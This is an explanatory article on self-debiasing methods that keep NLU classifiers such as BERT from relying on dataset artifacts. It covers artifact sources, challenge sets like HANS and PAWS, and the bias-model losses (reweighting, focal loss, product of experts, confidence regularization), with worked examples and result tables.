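# Self-debiasing frameworks for robust natural language understanding

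## What are dataset artifacts, and how is reliance on them measured?

Self-debiasing frameworks are training methods that aim to keep text-classifying language models from relying on surface patterns that predict the right answer in one dataset but fail elsewhere. Nobody has to name the patterns in advance, because a weaker model flags the training examples that such a pattern can solve. Researchers have developed these frameworks since about 2020 for natural language understanding (NLU), the part of AI that deals with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

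A dataset artifact is a surface pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task itself. Many papers call it a dataset bias. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys the forms shortcuts take. Suppose most contradictions in a training set contain the word "not". Labeling every example that contains "not" a contradiction is then a shortcut. A contradiction that contains "not" is a biased example, since the artifact alone gives the right label. An entailment that contains "not" is an anti-biased example, since the artifact points to the wrong label.

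*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses "label bias" to mean a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but shifts substantially at test time. That definition would also cover gender in a hiring system, but the NLU work is about word patterns, not social prejudice. In research on text generation, "self-debiasing" also refers to an unrelated technique with which a language model lowers the probability of its own offensive output.

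### Three tasks and one model

Most of the experiments use three tasks. Each gives the model two pieces of text and a short list of labels.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives a hypothesis of each kind for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction. The example comes from SNLI, a corpus whose premises are photo captions. Debiasing studies more often train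 on MNLI, which has about 392,000 pairs from many genres of text.

FEVER, the standard dataset for fact verification, pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia and labels each pair "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, cite the claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network", which the evidence refutes because it describes the network as Spanish-language. The full FEVER task also requires a system to retrieve the evidence (*Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, 2020), but debiasing experiments give the model the evidence.

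Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training data are the Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 362,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled "duplicate" or "non-duplicate". In an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), "Flights to Florida from NYC" is a paraphrase of "Flights from New York to Florida", but "Flights from Florida to New York" is not, although it has exactly the same words as the original.

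The usual model is BERT, a neural network that its developers pre-trained on more than three billion words of text. BERT-base, the smaller standard version, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. It splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for every token, the token's representation at that layer, from the vectors of the layer below. A special classification token, CLS for short, stands before the first sentence, and its vector at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole pair. A small classifier turns this CLS vector into one score $z_c$ for each label $c$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

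$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained network further on examples of one task. For each example, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is now the correct label. This loss is the same whether the model reached the right answer by comparing the two sentences or by spotting the word "not".

### Where the artifacts come from

For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues think the workers relied on shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they negated something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. To write an entailment, they generalized, changing a dog to an animal, a beach to "outdoors", or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a cause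 or purpose that the premise does not mention. The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise has two dogs running through a field, the sample entailment generalizes this to animals outdoors, and the sample neutral hypothesis adds the purpose "to catch a stick". The similarity suggests that the guidelines influenced the workers, but nobody tested this by repeating the task with different guidelines.

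Workers also seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. This creates an overlap artifact, in which shared words signal entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI examples whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and found that 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. The 261 are weak counterevidence to the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut based on negation.

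FEVER acquired its artifacts in a similar way. Annotators altered original claims to produce false ones, often by inserting a negative phrase. Schuster and colleagues ranked such phrases by local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)},$$

where $w$ is a phrase and $l$ a label. The logarithm grows as the phrase makes the label more likely than it is on average, and the factor $p(w,l)$ keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. For the label "refutes", the top two-word phrase is "did not": 83% of its occurrences in the training claims carry that label. In the development set, the held-out part on which researchers check their models, the share is 90%.

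The artifact in QQP comes from how question pairs were selected, since the questions themselves were not written for the dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, the non-duplicates are mostly pairs of related questions, and few of these pairs share most of their words. Only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words in a different order are not paraphrases, so high word overlap predicts the "duplicate" label.

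Any single phrase covers little of a dataset. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "nobody is" 1,784 times among SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs, always with the label contradiction. There are many artifacts and most appear in few examples, so listing them all by hand is hard.

### Removing one of the two sentences

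The hypothesis-only test is an easy way to measure how well the artifacts together predict the labels. A researcher trains a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, accuracy well above the share of the most common label has to come mostly from patterns in the hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at single words and word pairs, could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% on MNLI's main test set, where that gives 35.4%. In December 2025, Román Jaimes ran the same test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT. The model scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences, while chance is about 33%. Román Jaimes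 argues that the baseline for an NLI model should be the hypothesis-only score of 61.6% rather than chance, and this seems right.

A hypothesis-only test shows whether a dataset's artifacts can predict its labels, but a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis might not use them. To measure reliance more directly, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), then tested models trained normally on both sentences. ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part, and 86.2% and 59.3% on the same parts of MNLI. Gaps this large are consistent with heavy reliance on artifacts, although some of the hard examples may be harder for other reasons.

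The equivalent for FEVER is a claim-only test, in which the model sees the claim but no evidence. BERT scored 61.7%, compared with a majority baseline of 33.3%. BERT may have learned some of the facts during pre-training, since its training text included Wikipedia. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence encoder on the claims twice, once with pre-trained word vectors and once with random ones, which contain no world knowledge. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so world knowledge accounts for only a small part of the effect. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports almost the same claim-only score, 61.5%, for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT that reached 88.9% with the evidence.

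Deleting a sentence cannot expose the overlap artifact, because overlap exists only between two sentences.

### Challenge sets

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. The artifacts are present in this data too, as the figures for "did not" show, so a model that relies on them can score well. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data with a different distribution. A challenge set is an OOD test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

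HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, tests whether models trained on MNLI rely on three related rules. Under the broadest, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule covers only unbroken stretches of the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't imply it. The narrowest rule covers only complete grammatical units, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs generated from each template, the dataset contains 30,000 pairs. It has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in these sentences. A model that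 used only the overlap rule would always answer "entailment" and score 50%.

HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and trained linguists 97%. But McCoy and colleagues point out that the crowd workers' errors fell about equally on both labels, so the overlap rule does not explain them.

In FEVER Symmetric, clues in the claim don't predict the label. For each of 239 original pairs, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair that has the same label but states the opposite fact. The second Telemundo claim describes the network as Spanish-language and its evidence describes it as English-language, so the label is again "refutes". Swapping the evidence between the two claims yields two "supports" pairs. The full set has 956 pairs and two labels. Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that looked only at the claim could reach at most 50% accuracy.

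PAWS tests whether models trained on QQP rely on word overlap, as HANS does for MNLI. Zhang and colleagues tagged the words of Quora questions by type, used a program to swap words of the same type, and filtered out unnatural results with a language model. One resulting pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". They kept the pairs on which at least four of five human judges agreed. This left 12,665 Quora pairs, including a test set of 677. PAWS uses the same labels as QQP, and 31.3% of all the pairs are true paraphrases. If the same share holds in the test set, a model that labeled every high-overlap pair a paraphrase would score about 31%, and one that labeled every such pair a non-paraphrase would score about 69%.

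Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, report the following accuracies for BERT-base after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training data | ID accuracy (%) | Challenge set | Test pairs | Pure shortcut (%) | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | HANS | 30,000 | 50 | 62.4 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | FEVER Symmetric | 956 | 50 | 55.1 |
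| QQP | 91.0 | PAWS (Quora part) | 677 | about 31 | 33.5 |

On FEVER Symmetric and PAWS, BERT scores within about five points of a model that uses only the shortcut. It does better on HANS, but unevenly. In McCoy and colleagues' own run, it correctly classified 39% of the misleading pairs that involve two people joined by "and", but 0% of those that only swap subject and object.

These baselines vary between studies. For BERT-base on FEVER Symmetric, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) also reports 55.1%, while Utama and colleagues report 63.1%. This eight-point difference is as large as many of the gains that debiasing papers report, so a gain is best compared with the baseline in the same paper.

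BERT can score much higher. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, which similarly improved accuracy on HANS without reducing it on MNLI. The low scores therefore come more from a shortage of counterexamples in the ordinary training data than from a limit of the network. But someone has to know about an artifact before they can write counterexamples to it, and Schuster and colleagues judged a symmetric training set for FEVER too expensive to build.

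## How does a bias model change what the main model learns?

Several research groups have looked for ways to keep the existing data, rather than write new counterexamples, and learn less from the examples whose labels can be predicted from an artifact. To find those examples, they train a bias model, a deliberately limited second model that learns the shortcut. The model they want to use is called the main model.

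If researchers already know the artifact, they can build the bias model by hand. For the overlap artifact in MNLI, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a linear classifier on five features of each sentence pair, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Without the sentences as input, the classifier could use only overlap to make predictions. They then froze it and trained the main model with a loss that depends on both models' probabilities. At test time they used the main model alone. Self-debiasing frameworks obtain the bias model without specifying the artifact, but they reuse the losses described below.

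### Reweighting, focal loss and product of experts

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the main model gives the correct label, and $b_c$ the probability that the bias model gives it. Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight that falls as the bias model grows more confident in the right answer:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1-b_c)\,\log p_c$$

The end-to-end framework of Ghaddar and colleagues uses a thresholded version of this weight. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise the weight to a power $\gamma$ and call the result debiased focal loss:

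$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-b_c)^{\gamma}\,\log p_c$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is plain reweighting. They use $\gamma = 2$, which shrinks the weight of biased examples much further.

Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and applies the ordinary loss to the result:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}, \qquad L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log q_c$$

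Training changes only the main model. If the bias model already gives the right answer, the product of the two models' predicted probabilities is nearly right too, so teaching the main model the same thing would barely reduce the loss.

Suppose the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each. The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$. If the example is biased, the bias model might give the right label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, so $q_c = 0.36/0.39 = 0.92$ and the product-of-experts (PoE) loss is 0.08. Reweighting gives almost the same loss, $(1 - 0.9) \times 0.92 = 0.09$.

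If the example is anti-biased, the bias model might put 0.9 on the wrong label that the shortcut favors and 0.05 on the right one. The product is now 0.02 for the right label and 0.27 for that wrong label. This makes $q_c$ about 0.07 and the PoE loss 2.72, about three times the ordinary loss. The reweighted loss is $0.95 \times 0.92 = 0.87$, slightly less than the ordinary one.

These losses affect training through their gradients. The gradient on the right label's score $z_c$ (its logit) is the rate at which the loss changes as $z_c$ rises. Training moves $z_c$ against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises $z_c$. The ordinary loss is $-z_c + \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, and its gradient is $p_c - 1$. Reweighting multiplies the loss by the constant $1-b_c$, so the gradient becomes $(1-b_c)(p_c-1)$. For PoE, $q$ is the softmax of $z_k + \log b_k$, and since $\log b_k$ is fixed, the same derivation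 gives $q_c - 1$.

| Loss | Biased example: loss | Biased example: gradient | Anti-biased example: loss | Anti-biased example: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | −0.60 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| Reweighting | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.87 | −0.57 |
| Debiased focal ($\gamma=2$) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.83 | −0.54 |
| PoE | 0.08 | −0.08 | 2.72 | −0.93 |

All three debiasing losses weaken the gradient on the biased example, but only PoE also strengthens it on the anti-biased one, from −0.60 to −0.93. Reweighting can't do this because its weight, $1-b_c$, never exceeds one. PoE strengthens the gradient whenever $b_c$ is smaller than $\sum_j p_j b_j$, the average of the bias model's probabilities weighted by the main model's.

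Some of this difference is only a matter of scale. Adam, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients, so the ratio between the two examples' gradients also matters. The anti-biased gradient is about 12 times the biased one under PoE, about 10 times under reweighting, and about 90 times under focal loss, which makes focal loss the most aggressive of the three by this measure.

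With PoE, the main model also keeps receiving gradients on an anti-biased example after it classifies the example correctly, as *Learning from others' mistakes* points out. If the main model assigns 0.9 to the right label and 0.05 to each of the others, the ordinary gradient has shrunk to −0.10, but the PoE gradient is still −0.51 because the main model has to outweigh the bias model's wrong prediction before the product is right.

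He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same loss independently and showed that, up to a constant, it is the ordinary loss plus $\log\sum_k b_k p_k$. This extra term is large when both models give the same label high probability, so PoE in effect penalizes agreement with the bias model. If the bias model gives the correct label probability 1, the gradient of the extra term cancels the ordinary gradient, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias model gives every label the same probability, the extra term is constant and training proceeds as usual.

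### What the main model converges to

With enough data, PoE training makes the product of the two models match the label probabilities in the training data, $P(y\mid x)$. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the main model's own probabilities are then proportional to $P(y\mid x)/b_y$, where $b_y$ is the bias model's probability for label $y$.

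PoE teaches the main model the label probabilities that the rest of the input supports only if the artifact and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the labels are about equally common, and the bias model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a task has two labels, and high overlap alone makes entailment 80% likely while the rest of the pair alone makes it 60% likely. Together they make it 86% likely, which is what ordinary training converges to. PoE divides the two labels' probabilities by 0.8 and 0.2 and rescales them to sum to one, which recovers the 60%. But if the bias model is overconfident and gives entailment 0.95, the same calculation leaves only 24%, and the main model predicts the wrong label.

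An overconfident bias model can therefore hurt the main model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data. For two labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when the bias model gives that predicted label more than its true probability, as 0.95 exceeds 0.86 here. They also found that hand-built bias models for MNLI and FEVER give inaccurate probabilities. They correct the bias model's probabilities before training the main model, for example by dividing its logits by a single fitted number. This consistently raised out-of-distribution accuracy in their experiments.

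Reweighting has a different target, proportional to $P(y\mid x)(1-b_y)$. With two labels this is the same as the PoE target, because $1-b_1$ equals $b_2$. With three labels it can be much weaker. Clark and colleagues tested such a case by adding a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled one label out. A bias model that uses only the token gives the remaining two labels about 0.5 each. Reweighting then gives nearly all examples the same weight and changes little. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with PoE. A model trained on random tokens, which had no artifact to learn, reached 78.9%.

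PoE failed in another of their synthetic tests, where the independence assumption does not hold. The first token usually matched the label, and a second token, which only the main model could see, indicated when the first was random. In those cases, the main model learned to subtract the bias model's expected error in advance. This reversed the shortcut, so the main model gave the label named by the first token an average probability of only 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it 33%.

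Their solution, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much the bias model counts on each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a non-negative number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. The formula reduces to PoE when $g = 1$ and to ordinary training when $g = 0$. In the synthetic test, $g$ fell to about 0 when the first token was random and rose to about 1.9 when it was informative. Accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for PoE.

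The risk is that the main model learns the shortcut itself and sets $g$ to zero everywhere. This happened on a reading-comprehension dataset, where $g$ averaged 0.13. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which forces the bias model's contribution away from uniform. They had no separate out-of-distribution data for tuning, so they chose the penalty's strength on the test sets, which they acknowledge as a caveat. Xiong and colleagues add that learned-mixin lacks the PoE guarantee because $g$ is trained.

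### Training the bias model and the main model together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the bias model and the main model in a single run. For HANS, the bias model is a network with two hidden layers of six units. Its inputs indicate whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken sequence of words, whether it is a complete unit in the premise's grammatical structure, and how many tokens the two sentences share. Other inputs measure the similarity between BERT's vectors for the two sentences.

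The bias model learns with its own ordinary loss, and the main model's PoE or focal loss uses the bias model's current probabilities. If the two models share layers, such as a sentence encoder, the bias model's loss does not update those layers, because that update would make them encode the artifact.

Over four runs, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% to 66.3% with PoE and to 69.3% with focal loss. With focal loss, accuracy averaged over the three overlap rules rose from 25% to 49% on the misleading pairs but fell from 98% to 90% on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. Choosing $\gamma = 3$ raised overall accuracy to 72.0%, but that value was selected on HANS.

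With a bias model that took only the claim as input, PoE raised accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, compared with 64.0% for focal loss.

This training was end-to-end but not self-debiasing, because the researchers had to know about the overlap artifact and design features for it. The benefit did not extend to artifacts they had not specified. When they used a hypothesis-only bias model on MNLI instead, accuracy with PoE rose by 1.7 points on hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but fell by 1.5 points on HANS. Using both bias models at once improved both results, but researchers still have to list the artifacts.

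### The lost training signal

A biased example can still be useful. A contradiction that contains "not" may also be a good example of how two sentences contradict each other, but all the losses above reduce what the main model learns from it. Clark and colleagues note that this effectively shrinks the training set. They write that the main model would ideally have to solve these examples without relying on the bias, and they suspect that this requires finer control over how it solves each one.

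Debiasing can greatly reduce in-distribution accuracy when the main model is weak. Karimi Mahabadi et al. trained InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on SNLI with focal loss. It gained 4.1 points on the hard examples, but its accuracy on the full test set fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT lost only one point. He et al. found that deleting every example the bias model got right reduced in-distribution accuracy even more than PoE did.

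*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) shows that the drop in accuracy of a PoE model trained on MNLI comes largely from the biased examples. Multiplying the bias model's predictions back in at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS score.

There are simple ways to soften the loss. *Learning from others' mistakes* adds the ordinary loss to the PoE loss. In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the bias model's probabilities during training, so that biased examples count for more toward the end. If taken too far, both methods let the main model learn some of the shortcut.

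*Mind the Trade-off* proposes confidence regularization, which keeps every example but limits how confident the main model should become on it. It needs a third model, the teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model and learns from the whole dataset with the ordinary loss. The teacher's probabilities $t_j$ replace the single correct label as the training target, after a correction that depends on the bias model:

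$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-b_c}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_c}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j s_j \log p_j$$

When $b_c$ is near 0, the target is the teacher's output. As $b_c$ approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels. The gradient on the correct label's logit is $p_c - s_c$.

Suppose the teacher gives the right label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. On the earlier biased example, the target becomes 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The main model already gives these probabilities, so the gradient is zero. If it became more confident, the gradient would turn positive and push the score back down. Reweighting, by contrast, only slows learning from a biased example, and the loss still falls as $p_c$ approaches 1. On the anti-biased example, the target for the right label is 0.89 and the gradient is −0.49, so confidence regularization doesn't amplify anti-biased examples either.

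The table compares the losses on BERT-base trained on MNLI. Each loss is used with a bias model built from overlap features, and each change is relative to ordinary training in the same study.

| Loss | Study | HANS accuracy (%) | Change on HANS | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 69.2 | +6.8 | −0.7 |
| PoE | Clark and colleagues | 67.9 | +5.5 | −1.3 |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | 64.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
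| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Clark and colleagues | 66.2 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| PoE, joint training | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 66.3 | +4.4 | −0.3 |
| Debiased focal, joint training | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 69.3 | +7.4 | −0.6 |
| PoE | *Mind the Trade-off* | 69.2 | +8.1 | −1.6 |
| Confidence regularization | *Mind the Trade-off* | 69.1 | +8.0 | +0.1 |

The HANS scores vary too much to rank the best methods. PoE alone ranges from 66.3% to 69.2% across the three studies, and its standard deviation over five runs in *Mind the Trade-off* was 2.6 points. Confidence regularization has the advantage of reaching about the same HANS score as PoE without losing accuracy on MNLI. Some of its gain comes from the teacher alone, since training on the teacher's unmodified output raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%.

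Confidence regularization worked much less well on QQP. The overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the QQP training examples, and the bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most QQP targets are therefore close to uniform and contain little information. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while PoE raised it to 49.9%. However, PoE lowered accuracy on the true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularization kept it at 91.0%. With so few unbiased examples, neither loss could improve accuracy on non-paraphrases without reducing it on paraphrases.

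### A small study from 2026

These losses are still in use. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (April 2026) trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model of the same architecture. Test accuracy was 89.3% with ordinary training and 89.1% with debiasing. The share of test examples on which the two models gave the same answer fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

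The loss weights each example by roughly $1/m^{1.5}$, where $m$ is the bias model's highest probability for any label, right or wrong. This is not a product of experts, despite the title. In the worked example above, $m$ is 0.9 for both the biased and the anti-biased example, so both get the same low weight, whereas PoE emphasizes the anti-biased one.

The agreement figure is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would still agree with the bias model wherever the bias model is right, so the ideal value is the bias model's accuracy, not zero. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure can't be right for this test, because a main model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with the bias model on at least 46.8% of examples, more than the 45.0% reported. The lower figure is well below the 61.6% that Román Jaimes obtained from hypotheses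 alone with the same kind of model, which suggests that Mathew's bias model missed many of the artifacts.

The study uses one small model and one dataset, and does not test on HANS or another standard challenge set. Its comparison of different debiasing strengths is labeled "simulated". The study provides some evidence that reweighting can lower agreement with a hypothesis-only model without much loss of performance on SNLI, but little evidence about PoE or robustness to other artifacts.

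## How can biased examples be found when the bias is unknown?

The debiasing losses all need a bias model, and so far researchers have built it for an artifact they already knew about. Self-debiasing replaces that knowledge with the assumption that shortcuts are easier for networks to learn than the task. If this is right, a network with too little training or too few parameters for the task will learn mostly shortcuts, and the examples it confidently gets right are probably biased.

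### A label code in the training data

Utama and colleagues tested whether BERT learns shortcuts early by adding an artificial shortcut to MNLI. They attached a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They made four versions of the dataset, in which the number matched the true label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these examples and a wrong label in the rest. They also made two test sets from the same held-out pairs, a biased set in which the number was always right and an anti-biased set in which it was always wrong. A model that relied only on the number would score 100% on the biased set and 0% on the anti-biased set.

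BERT came close to both values after seeing a small fraction of the training data. This happened with all four versions, and most clearly when the number was right 90% of the time.

The two test sets differ only in the number, so the number must explain the gap between them. But this artifact is unusually easy to learn because it is a single token that always has the same form and has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. By contrast, a model has to compare two sentences to use word overlap, and negation often does affect whether one sentence contradicts another. The experiment therefore shows that BERT learns a very simple artifact before it learns the task, but not that it learns every natural artifact early or that everything it learns early is an artifact.

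### The two-stage framework

The obvious way to get a bias model is to stop training the main model early. Utama and colleagues tried this by training for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 5,000 examples with the added numbers. The model followed the number, with 93% accuracy on the biased test set and 5% on the anti-biased one, but it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. Such probabilities are nearly useless for reweighting, because a biased example would get a weight of 0.6 and an anti-biased one about 0.7.

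Training for three epochs on 2,000 examples gave a confident model with 98% and 8% accuracy on the two sets. If it gives its predicted label a probability of 0.95, the weights become 0.05 and about 0.98. However, this model scored 61% on ordinary MNLI examples without a number, compared with 40% for the one-epoch model. It had therefore learned something besides the number during the longer training, perhaps natural artifacts, part of the task, or both.

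The full framework has four steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the training set and fine-tune a copy of the main model on it for several epochs. Utama and colleagues used 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four epochs for QQP.
2. Freeze this copy, which is now the bias model, and run it on the training examples outside the sample. It may have memorized the sample itself, so its confidence there would mean little.
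3. Record the probability $b_c$ that it gives the correct label of each example. A value near 1 suggests a biased example, and a value near 0 means the bias model made a confident error.
4. Train the main model from the original pre-trained weights with reweighting, PoE or confidence regularization, using the recorded probabilities.

Utama and colleagues used only training data to choose the sample size and the number of epochs. They looked for a bias model with 60% to 70% accuracy on the unseen training examples and a confidence above 0.9 in more than 90% of its predictions. A well-calibrated model with that much confidence would be right more than 80% of the time, so they deliberately selected an overconfident one. Overconfidence sharpens the difference between biased and anti-biased examples, but Xiong and colleagues showed that PoE can push the main model toward wrong answers when the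 bias model is overconfident.

They also tested whether such bias models pick up natural artifacts. Ten of them, trained on different samples of MNLI, scored 79–85% on examples that a simple overlap classifier gets right and 56–59% on the rest. When the split came from a hypothesis-only classifier, they scored 72–77% and 48–50%. The bias models therefore use both artifacts fairly consistently. But they also scored well above random guessing (33%) on the examples the simple classifiers get wrong, so they must have learned something beyond the artifact used for each split. One run failed to learn and stayed at 33%, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample.

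### Annealing

A bias model that captures several artifacts flags more examples than one built for a single artifact, so the main model loses more of its training signal. Utama and colleagues reduce this loss by flattening the bias model's probabilities as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$, they replace each probability $b_j$ with

$$b_j^{(t)} = \frac{b_j^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_k^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-(1-a)\frac{t}{T}$$

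The exponent $\alpha_t$ falls linearly from 1 to a chosen minimum $a$. Suppose the bias model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. At an exponent of 0.5, these become about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. If the first label is correct, the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.32. At an exponent of 0, all three labels get probability one third and every example counts equally.

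In the main experiments $a$ was 0.8, a mild setting that lowers the 0.9 probability only to 0.83 by the end of training. Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same as dividing the logits by a number. Xiong and colleagues also do this to correct an overconfident bias model, but they fit the number to data, while annealing follows a fixed schedule.

Utama and colleagues tried lower values of $a$ with reweighting on QQP. Scores on PAWS stayed reasonably high down to $a = 0.6$, but with $a = 0$ the main model's results fell to those of ordinary training, so a model that has avoided a shortcut can still learn it late in training.

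### Comparison with known-bias methods

The table gives BERT-base accuracies, averaged over five runs for the self-debiased models. "Known" means researchers built the bias model for the artifact the challenge set tests.

| Loss | Bias model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | FEVER (%) | FEVER Symmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | known | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 |
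| Reweighting | self-debiasing | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Reweighting | self-debiasing, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| PoE | known | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 |
| PoE | self-debiasing | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| PoE | self-debiasing, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 |
| Confidence regularization | known | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularization | self-debiasing | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
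| Confidence regularization | self-debiasing, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 |

On HANS, self-debiasing comes within 1.4 points of the known-bias version for every loss, even though it uses no information about word overlap. With reweighting and PoE, it loses about two more points on MNLI than the known-bias version, and annealing recovers roughly half of that.

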